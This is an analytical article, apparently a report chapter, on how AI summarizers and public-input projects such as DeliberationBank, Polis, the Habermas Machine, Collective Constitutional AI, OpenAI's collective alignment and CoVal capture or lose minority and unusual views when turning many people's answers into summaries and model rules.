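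A reviewer could still fail a summary for a bad omission if they decided that it made the summary useless. But a clear and accurate summary of most of a claim could pass even if it left out one decisive threat. The failure rate by the pilot's standard might therefore be higher than 22%. It could also be lower, because reviewers may have failed some summaries that were accurate and complete but badly organized.

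None of these figures has a human baseline. The pilot's comparison group worked without summaries, and the Home Office has not published a test of caseworkers' own summaries using the same form. Tired officials with 50 pages to read may well leave out important facts too. The 22% figure therefore shows that the tool makes many errors, but not whether it makes more than a person would.

The Home Office says the summary is only an aid. In a written answer of 28 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department told MPs that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to make the decision. A spokesperson later told WIRED that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*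 (2026). The department has also resisted disclosing how it evaluated pilot tests of its asylum AI tools, and the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that it could withhold this information.

The rule that officials read everything would be a good safeguard if they follow it closely. Illingworth argues that the time saving undermines the rule, because officials would otherwise have spent those 23 minutes on the transcript. This is a fair worry, but the saving doesn't prove that anyone skips pages, since a reader who already knows the outline of a case can get through a long transcript faster. The more likely problem is that officials read with the summary in mind and pay less attention to anything it leaves out. To keep the system simple, the designers also left references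 to the transcript out of the pilot's summaries, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

Claimants are best placed to notice a missing fact, and they can correct the record of their interview. But Illingworth reports that they never see the summary, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it has used AI on their claim. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group warns that denying them the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law.

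## Minority and unusual views in summaries of many people

A summary of 400 interviews has to leave out some people's views, while a summary of one interview can, in principle, include everything important that the person said. Researchers measure coverage, which is how much of one person's view a reader could find in the summary. Language models appear to cover minority views somewhat worse than common ones. It is hard to tell how much of this difference is a fault, because even a good summary of many people includes less about rare views.

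### Three kinds of minority view

The simplest kind of unusual view is one that few people hold. If 11 of 400 respondents want an AI model to treat teenagers differently, their view is rare, whether or not they know it.

People can also misjudge how common their own views are. A man who wants AI to stay out of medicine may assume that everyone else is enthusiastic, although a third of the respondents agree with him. The carer probably makes the opposite mistake. She may well think that any mother would make an exception for a 15-year-old, and would be surprised that only ten other people mentioned it.

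Finally, a statement can be far in meaning from the rest. Software estimates this with the same kind of distances it uses to cluster similar statements. The method picks out unusual reasons and examples as well as unusual views. Someone who wants a model to explain tablets "the way my dad did, he was a chemist" might be an outlier, even though plenty of people want patient explanations. But eleven people who all wrote "not for teenagers" would be close together, so software that looks for isolated statements could miss them.

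### Coverage in DeliberationBank

The most detailed evidence comes from DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The team asked ten questions on subjects such as tipping, refugees and vaccination, putting each to a separate group of 300 people in the United States, and collected 3,000 written opinions in total. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

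Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people assigned to each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. In addition, they compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

Asking people to rate every new summary would be slow, so the team trained a small judge model on 3,600 of these judgments. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The team used it to compare 18 models, scoring each summary against every opinion it summarized. Averaged over the four qualities, scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from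 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority views, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the United States, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. The self-described minority were respondents who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.

Separately, software looked for statements that were far in meaning from the rest. It gave each one a local outlier factor:

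outlier factor = average density around the 20 nearest statements / density around the statement itself

A typical statement scores about 1, and a statement whose neighbours' surroundings are three times as crowded as its own scores 3. The team selected the highest-scoring 10% of statements within each stance on tariffs and within each of eight topics in the answers about AI.

The gap for each group is the average coverage score of everyone else minus the average for that group:

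| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Statements far in meaning from the rest | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen opinions | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The random groups made up the same share of opinions as the outliers, so comparing a small group with a large one does not explain the gaps. When the team repeated the outlier test on all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models.

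Feeling unusual had little to do with being an outlier. The two groups had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.09 for tariffs and 0.10 for AI, where 1 means identical groups. The study also reports an intersection rate of 0.018 for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 respondents, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance for groups of those sizes.

The examples in the study help explain why. One person who felt unusual was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common position. Another wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race but did not consider this a minority view, and a third used AI to ferment kombucha.

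Neither test directly measures what happens to a view that few people hold, such as the exception for teenagers. The test of outliers is probably closer, but only when the few people who hold the view also express themselves unusually.

### How much the gaps show

A gap of 0.036 sounds negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale is misleading. To combine ratings and comparisons, the team converted each rating with the formula

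score = (rating + 1) / 8

so ratings from 1 to 5 fill only the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and one rating point is worth 0.125. The average gap for outliers is therefore about 0.3 of a point, and the largest gap on tariffs is about 0.6 of a point. The latter is also slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The published averages also don't show whether the loss was spread evenly or concentrated in a few opinions. The gap of 0.036 could mean that every unusual opinion lost 0.3 of a point, or that one in ten lost about three points, falling from "slightly good" to "poor", while the rest lost nothing. The second would be much worse for a developer trying to find exceptions to a rule.

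A bigger doubt is that nobody asked the people in the minority groups to rate the summaries. All the scores in the table are the judge model's predictions, which correlated only moderately with human ratings of coverage (0.47). The judge may do worse on unusual text. If it has rarely seen anything like the kombucha answer, it might give a low score to a summary that covers hobbies well. The random groups don't rule this out, because most randomly chosen opinions are ordinary.

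This objection applies less to the result for self-described minorities, which includes the largest gap, because most of their statements were not outliers. But that gap could also arise because the original raters scored how well a summary reflected their own perspective. Suppose 80% of people expect tariffs to do harm, 20% expect them to help, and a summary reports exactly that. Someone in the 20% could reasonably feel that most of the summary is about other people and give it a 3, while someone in the 80% gives it a 4. A judge model trained on such ratings would then produce a gap even for a flawless summary.

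In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, coverage did not consistently rise or fall with an opinion's position in the list for the two models tested. The introduction also lists order bias among the paper's findings, but these results do not support that. A developer probably doesn't need to worry much about whose testimony comes first in the prompt, at least with up to 1,000 short answers.

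The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The instructions may also have been part of the problem, since they asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention minority views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses an alternative in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. With larger models, this can improve coverage of minority opinions, but it is less reliable with small ones, which may miscount.

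### When leaving a view out is an error

Whether a summary should include a rare view depends on which of two kinds of summary a developer needs. A proportional summary shows how common each view is, so it gives most of its space to what most people think. A map of positions shows which views exist, so it has to include the rare ones, although it can describe them briefly. For example, a proportional summary of how AI has changed people's lives can leave out the kombucha answer, but a map of everything people use AI for should include it.

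The choice between these standards can change which method looks better. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Amazon, tested ways of choosing a few reviews for a model to summarize. It compared a new method, which picks reviews whose mix of positive and negative opinions matches the whole collection, with an older one, which picks reviews as different from each other as possible. The new method led by 8 percentage points when a panel of language models judged whether the answers showed how common each view was, but the two were about equal when the panel judged only whether the answers mentioned every perspective.

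Thakur and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of opinions that would have to move along a scale by how far they would have to move. Their scale runs from −30 (very negative) to +30 (very positive). Suppose 60% of a hotel's guests are at +20 and 40% are at −20 because they found it noisy. If all the chosen reviews are at +20, the distance is 0.4 × 40 = 16.

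This works well for hotels, but it could easily fail on testimony about AI. People who want straight answers about medicines for everyone and people who want them for everyone except teenagers might all be at +20. A selection that left out the exception would then have a distance of zero. Sampling every view in proportion could also leave it out. If 11 of 400 people make the exception, a proportional sample of 20 answers should contain 0.55 of them, so it could contain none and still be as close as possible to the right mix.

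Still, proportionality does not always justify leaving out a rare view. If 11 of 400 people hold a view, their share of a 200-word summary is about five and a half words, which is enough for "a few would exempt teenagers." A view that only one person holds would get half a word, so a strictly proportional summary of that length has to omit it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) argues for representing views in proportion to how common they are, rather than equally. It acknowledges that a system that represents opinions faithfully could also surface fringe or harmful ones, and suggests that weighting by prevalence reduces this risk. This is a good reason not to give a fringe view as much space as a common one, but a much weaker reason to omit it from material that a developer will use to write rules, because the developer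 can read the view and reject it.

Counting also makes silence look like disagreement when answers are open-ended. Eleven people mentioned teenagers, but the other 389 did not say that teenagers should get the same answers as adults. Most of them probably weren't thinking about teenagers. If the interviewer had asked everyone the carer's follow-up question, perhaps half would have made the same exception.

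For a training target, a list of positions with a count for each is usually safer than a proportional summary. The counts should distinguish people who rejected a view from people who never mentioned it. A proportional summary is better for a developer who wants to know what most people care about, but it captures exceptions poorly, and many of the instructions people give about AI are exceptions.

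### Votes and opinion groups in Polis

People may share a view they didn't mention, and one way to find out is to ask them about each other's statements. Polis, an online platform used by governments including Taiwan's, lets participants submit short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for comments that have support in every group. If the carer posted "AI should be more careful with teenagers", the votes would show whether her view was rare or whether others shared it but hadn't thought to mention it.

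In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude as a summarizer of these conversations. They mainly used a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve the area. The model received batches of comments with their vote counts, summarized each batch and merged the summaries.

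The team judged that the summaries agreed with their manual analysis, but the printed examples are vague about unusual views. One summary mentions "a few lighthearted or isolated comments" without giving the topic of any of them. Another reports that one group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis. The team points out that this leaves the group's position unclear.

Claude also wrote new statements that everyone might support, including one that all residents want a safe, supportive and thriving community. The team did not put these statements to a vote, but the one about community would probably have passed easily, because it leaves out everything the residents disagreed about. A developer who used it as a principle would learn almost nothing about how a model should behave.

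That Claude model is more than three years old, and in the first experiments it could read only a small part of the conversation at once. The team's proposals are less dated. Small and colleagues argue that readers must be able to see what a summary has left out. They suggest having a model score how well the summary represents each comment, so that a person can look at the worst-covered ones. They also suggest showing the summary to the participants for correction.

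They also propose testing whether a reader could use a summary to predict how each participant voted. The summary would have failed to represent the people whose votes remained hard to predict. This test could find someone with an unusual combination of ordinary views, whom a search for unusual statements would miss.

However, grouping people by their votes does not protect every minority view. The Bowling Green conversation had two opinion groups. Requiring support from both protects a view that one group holds, but not a view held by 11 people scattered across the two. The team warns that adding model-written statements must not turn the process back into majority rule.

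### Minority critiques in the Habermas Machine

Participants can also correct a summary before anyone uses it. This is central to the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes a statement for a small group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024).

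Groups usually had five members, who each privately wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best. The members ranked several of these statements themselves and privately criticized the winner. The system then wrote new versions based on the criticisms, and the members ranked those too.

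To see how much influence the minority had, the team placed every opinion and group statement on a line running from agreement to disagreement. They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in

position of statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

The average minority made up 29% of its group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The critiques raised that weight to 0.36 in the revised statements. Participants also preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions written without them.

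This is encouraging, but the measure covers only where a statement falls between two sides. A statement could fall in the right place and still omit the minority's reasons. The groups were also small. One dissenter in a group of five is 20% of it, while the people who made an exception for teenagers are less than 3% of theirs. Tessler and colleagues suggest that models able to read more text could extend the method to hundreds of people, but they did not test this.

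In a separate experiment, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but their ratings for including the minority view did not differ significantly. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better. The experiment also had no critique phase for the human mediators, so it is unknown whether they would have given dissenters as much extra weight as the machine did after hearing their objections.

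The process changed some people's opinions too. The majority side grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. A developer who collected opinions only after such a process would accurately record what people thought by then, but would miss part of the original disagreement.

The critique step is probably the most useful part for testimony about AI, because the carer would notice at once if a draft left out her son. But she might not object to a statement that all families want safe and helpful AI, so the draft has to be specific enough to disagree with.

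### Guaranteed representation for groups

A developer could also set a rule for which minorities a summary must include. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this with ideas from the mathematics of voting. Its method produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants, instead of one statement for everybody.

Balanced justified representation is a rule for lists of k statements that represent n people. It gives any group of at least n/k people who share a view a claim to representation, so with 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 members. A list violates the rule if every member of such a group rates their assigned statement below some level, and another statement exists that they would all rate at or above that level.

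The method builds the list one statement at a time. It finds a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the method satisfies the rule if the language model can perfectly predict people's ratings and find the best possible statement. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

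A later version of the paper reports a pilot on abortion policy. GPT-4o produced five statements from the views of 100 people in the United States, and another 100 people rated them. Of the raters, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was only slightly lower, at 78, when GPT-4o used a simpler method and wrote the list from a single plain prompt.

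The pilot also shows that the guarantee does not cover views held by only a few people. The plain list included a statement in favour of criminalizing abortion in all cases, but the list from the more elaborate method did not. Five people gave that statement the highest rating and rated their assigned statements lower. Since the threshold was 20, leaving it out did not violate the guarantee. The plain list did worse by the same test, because as many as nine people shared a preference for a statement it lacked.

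For the 400 people in the medicines example, a list of five statements protects only groups of 80 or more. To protect the 11 who would exempt teenagers, the developer would need at least 37 statements, which is closer to a map of positions than a summary. The rule's advantage is that the developer has to choose the threshold openly. An ordinary summary also has a threshold below which views tend to disappear, but nobody knows what it is.

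### Answers that a model helped to write

All these methods assume that the original answers differed from one another. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants from a popular online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. That figure is a share of participants, not of answers. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the roughly 800 participants used the models very frequently. The most common reason for using them was needing help to express their thoughts.

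That help can remove the details that make a view distinctive. Zhang and colleagues compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with model-generated answers, and found the models' answers more alike and more positive. If the carer asked a chatbot to tidy up her reply, it might write, "I value clear information about medicines, while recognizing the importance of consulting a professional." Even a faithful summary of that sentence would state the opposite of one of her main wishes.

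More recent figures vary widely with where researchers recruit participants. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. Among people who took the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% on the research platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both figures are estimates, since nobody knows for certain who used a model.

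Answers from people flagged for suspected model use were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 for the others. When asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the flagged people covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others, but were less likely to ask for the data to be deleted. Some of these differences may reflect the platforms, because about 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific. But if model-written answers do mention more themes, they could make some concerns look common when few people hold them.

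This problem could also affect DeliberationBank, which recruited its participants through Prolific. Its team removed answers submitted unrealistically quickly, but the people Xu and Malkin flagged took at least as long as the others. If models wrote some of the opinions, those opinions would probably be similar in meaning, and an ordinary person's blunt answer could then count as an outlier.

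## How public answers have been turned into rules and rubrics for models

Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers published several attempts to turn public views about AI into something a model can follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that Americans had written and voted on. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview people and write down their values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used people's rankings of model answers to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) then built the rubrics in *CoVal* from criteria that the same participants had written and rated. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, published in March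 2026, are by far the largest collection but the least directly connected to a training target.

| Project | Who took part | What software or models did | What people did | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Grouped voters and scored statements by support | Participants wrote statements and voted; researchers merged and reworded them | Training an experimental model |
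| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Interviewed people and drafted "values cards" | Participants reviewed the cards and compared them | A proposed training target |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Compared rankings with the Model Spec, proposed and tested changes | Participants ranked answers and gave reasons; staff proposed and reviewed changes | Revising the Model Spec |
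| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Interviewed people, sorted answers and picked quotations | Researchers analysed the results and checked quotations | Informing how Anthropic builds Claude |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same 1,000 or so people as OpenAI | Cleaned, merged and selected criteria | Participants wrote and rated criteria; researchers reviewed the condensed set | A public dataset for studying and comparing models |

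### Principles chosen by vote

Huang and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything a constitution could not bring about. For example, they took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This was a sensible reason to leave the statement out, but the finished constitution doesn't show that anyone asked for it.

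Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement scores 0.765 if 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with it, and 0.65 if everyone in one group but only 65% of the other agrees. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement with unanimous support in one group needed about 72% support in the other. As a result, the constitution consists of statements that few people object to. Pressing "pass" lowered a statement's score as much as disagreeing with it.

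The team counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they took the best-supported public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted a fair comparison between the two documents and a constitution that would work with the existing training method. They acknowledge that other cut-offs were possible. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public one would have included more too.

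People did all the merging and rewording. Three researchers worked independently and settled their differences by discussion, and the published example of a merger loses very little meaning. The rewording changed the meaning more subtly when "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original could describe a minimum standard, which a blunt answer might meet. The new version favours the more respectful of any two answers, even if both are polite. Participants voted only on the original statements, not on the versions used in training.

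The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and language.

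That model's answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model may have been doing what people asked, since many of them wanted an impartial AI. A model can follow the public's instructions without sharing the public's opinions, so similarity of opinion is a poor measure of fidelity. The team did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

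### Looking for the value behind an opinion

Klingefjord and colleagues object that people can vote for the same statement and mean different things by it. Their examples from Collective Constitutional AI include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost everyone can agree with the second, including people who want the model to do opposite things.

They define a value more narrowly, adapting the philosopher Charles Taylor, as a criterion that someone uses in making a choice and that matters for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting somewhere intimate enough for a real conversation reflects a value, while needing a place that is open is only a practical requirement.

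In one trial, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. It turned each person's answers into a values card, a short description of what a good reply should pay attention to. One criterion was whether the model could help someone find wiser, more experienced people in their life. Participants then judged which of two cards held the wiser value in a particular situation. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation, a card and the card that people considered wiser.

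This format could suit the carer fairly well. It could treat an adult asking about her mother's tablets and a 15-year-old asking about his own as separate situations, with different cards at the top. The graph also keeps cards that lose a comparison, whereas the constitution drops statements that fall below a voting threshold.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Of the projects here, this comes closest to asking people whether the model had interpreted them correctly. But a person can be pleased with a card that leaves out their main point. The method deliberately records the values beneath positions such as "pro-life" instead of the positions themselves. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong, and wants the model to say so, might approve a card about seeking advice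 from wiser people. The card would describe something they care about, but a model that followed it would not do what they originally wanted.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training to future work, so the trial tested only the collection and comparison of values.

### Inferring rules from rankings

OpenAI's participants judged sample answers rather than proposing rules directly. They saw 5 to 20 prompts, each with four possible answers, then ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer, which later became the material for CoVal. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

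To find out where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an imprecise measure of how well the document matches public opinion. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Where the wording was vague, it could have relied on the preferences it had learned. Another model might have found more disagreement between the same document and public opinion.

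OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and people's reasons, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether people's written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this.

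Rankings are a limited test of a rule because very different rules can produce the same ranking. Suppose the carer ranks a direct answer about tablets first and a reply that sends her to the doctor last. "Answer medical questions directly" would fit her ranking, but so would "Never refer people to a doctor". Her written reason might show which she meant, if someone checks the rule against it. The researcher-led version did this, but OpenAI says it would be hard to scale to many more people.

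OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It did not show participants the final proposals. Staff adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. They weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI had already narrowed the range of views by focusing on preferences that participants shared and leaving their disagreements for future research. A view like the carer's exception would therefore have had little chance of becoming a proposal.

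### One main hope and several worries

Anthropic first interviewed an even larger group of 112,846 people, according to the study's appendix as quoted in the blog post *Compacting*. Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of these interviews, or 29%, as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", though some of the shortest may have been sincere.

The interviewer's instructions may also have affected what people talked about. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant reproduces an interview in which Claude asks people not to share health details or identifiable information about others. The request is good privacy practice, but a carer who followed it closely might not have mentioned her mother's tablets or her son's age.

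Anthropic used software to cluster the answers and derived categories from the clusters. Claude then assigned each person one main hope, from nine categories, and as many concerns as it found. The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8%), and the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%). People expressed 2.3 concerns on average.

Recording only one main hope per person makes other hopes look rarer than they are. "Learning and growth" was the main hope of 8.4% of interviewees, but Anthropic found that 33% substantively discussed learning as a benefit somewhere in the interview. Similarly, 11.1% mainly hoped for more free time, while 50% mentioned saving time as a benefit. These categories do not match exactly, but a developer who used the main-hope figures to measure how many people care about something would badly underestimate interest in learning.

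Putting each person in a single category also requires deciding which of their wishes is the real one. Many people first talked about productivity, then said when asked further that they wanted time with their families. One Colombian worker was pleased that AI had made it possible to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic reasonably treats the underlying hope as the important one, but this records only one wish for someone who wants both to work better and to get home earlier.

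Allowing several codes per interviewee avoids this problem but can lose the connection between concerns. The carer might receive the codes "overrestriction" (11.7% of interviewees), "unreliability", and harm to children and vulnerable groups (3%). All three would be accurate, but they would also fit someone who thinks AI is too restricted for children and not reliable enough for adults. A developer writing a rule would need to know which concern applied to whom.

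The 3% who worried about children and vulnerable groups appear in the main report only in a list of less common concerns. Since 3% of 80,508 is about 2,400 people, that category could contain more testimony than the OpenAI and Collective Constitutional AI projects combined. In a survey this large, reporting only a percentage can omit a lot of detail that would help in writing a rule.

According to *Compacting*, the appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", but neither that post nor Anthropic's main report says how often the classifiers agreed with human coders. *What do you want from AI?*, another commentary, reports that 97.6% of people gave substantive answers about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. These figures are encouraging about the quality of the interviews, but they don't show whether Claude categorized the answers correctly.

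The nearest comparison is an earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations with Claude, published in June 2025. Human and Claude labels matched 84.3% of the time for conversation type, 89.8% for whether Claude pushed back, and 93.9% for a filter that identified requests to create content. The interview classifiers may have done about as well, but they covered different categories and many more languages. Overall agreement would also be a poor measure of accuracy for a category as rare as the one for children and vulnerable groups.

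Anthropic has since used the interviews to answer questions that the interviewer did not ask. For *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations from passing remarks, and for about half of them it also inferred their career stage. Those it classified as early in their careers were much more likely to express concern about losing their jobs. The finding is plausible, but Claude inferred both career stage and concern about job loss from the same text. If it took a worried remark about junior positions as evidence both that the speaker was junior and that they feared losing their own job, that would create part of the pattern. Anthropic warns that the inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the results with direct questions.

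Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that they reinforced existing work and raised new research questions. Its report does not say that it used them as training data. On its privacy page, the company says that responses to the interviewer help it understand what users want and need, and study AI's effects on society and the economy. A coding error in this study could therefore influence a decision about Claude, but the published account does not link any answer to a specific rule.

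### From 15,000 criteria to four per prompt

Hitzig and colleagues released CoVal in a long and a short version, which makes it much easier to see what a language model removed. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), with the size of the number showing how much they cared. They could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only its writer's rating.

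Language models first removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or hard to apply, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". The remaining criteria, about 15,000 on 986 prompts (an average of 15.4 per prompt), make up CoVal-full. Hitzig and colleagues deliberately left in spelling mistakes and conflicting demands to preserve the range of views.

CoVal-core is the condensed version. A language model, with some human review, rewrote every criterion as something to do or avoid, with a positive weight, and merged criteria that meant the same thing. For each prompt, the process then selected up to four criteria that had high average ratings and did not conflict or overlap. About 95% of prompts have four and the rest have two or three, so the condensed rubrics have roughly a quarter as many criteria as the full ones.

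One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having more than one wife) in rural Senegal. The full rubric has 13 criteria. One calls for Islamic context to explain why people there practise and accept polygyny, and another calls for simple analogies, such as comparing the family to a small business. The condensed rubric keeps the analogies but drops the Islamic context. Its other three criteria call for a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, economic advantages with sources, and a mention of the effects on gender equality.

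The request for Islamic context may have lost out because another participant wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary. Hitzig and colleagues point out that the two requests conflict. But the printed example gives only the sign of each average rating, so a reader can't tell whether the loss came from this conflict, a low rating or a decision by the model. The request for analogies may simply have been rated higher. Still, religion could be essential to understanding the practice, while an analogy mainly affects how easy the answer is to read, and an average rating doesn't distinguish between these kinds of importance.

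Condensing also weakened one of the criteria that were kept. The original required the model to assess the effects on gender equality, including possible benefits and harms to women. The condensed version requires it only to "mention" them, so one vague sentence could be enough.

In another example, about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the condensed rubric did a better job of preserving an unusual idea. One participant suggested an income that would keep people from starving but not cover all their bills, so that they would still have a reason to work. CoVal-core calls for a discussion of how subsistence-level payments can maintain incentives. Another participant wanted the model to stay neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence for one side. The condensed rubric omits this exception and calls for pros and cons so that users can reach their own conclusion.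 A model following it would have no reason to take a side even if the evidence became overwhelming.

The rule against conflicting criteria can also exclude the question people disagree about. In a third prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women as leaders without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to object on moral grounds, while others wanted a neutral tone that did not scold. The condensed version, CoVal-core, contains neither demand, though it does include a criterion for challenging sexist stereotypes. Someone who read only CoVal-core would not know that participants had disagreed about the tone.

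### How CoVal weighs one person against many

In CoVal-full, every criterion that an answer satisfies contributes to its score:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

The total is divided by the highest score that any answer could achieve on that prompt. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but a criterion with 16 raters gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one.

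| Ratings | Mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 people average 4, all giving 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 people give 8 and four give −8 | 4 | 8 |
| Eight people give 10 and eight give −10 | 0 | 0 |

If the carer wrote "check whether the user is a teenager" and rated it 10, her criterion would count for more than one that 16 people rated 4 on average. It would take about 39 people with an average rating of 4 to match her. The formula therefore gives surprisingly high weight to a view that only one person wrote down, perhaps too high, since nobody else had a chance to rate it lower.

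The formula protects a minority much less when it objects to a shared criterion. In the third row, four people strongly oppose a criterion that the other 12 want, but the contribution is the same as if all 16 had mildly supported it. In the last row, an even split between strong support and strong opposition contributes zero, the same as if nobody cared.

CoVal-core has a simpler rule. Each surviving criterion is worth one point, and the score is the share of points an answer earns. The carer's criterion would therefore count as much as any other if it made the final four, and would otherwise count for nothing. Her high rating should help it, because the selection favours high averages. But Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. They do not report how many surviving criteria came from a single person.

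### Agreement with the crowd

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For each prompt, participants ranked the answer that the crowd had liked best in the original study and two rewrites of it. One rewrite used criteria from CoVal-full, and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

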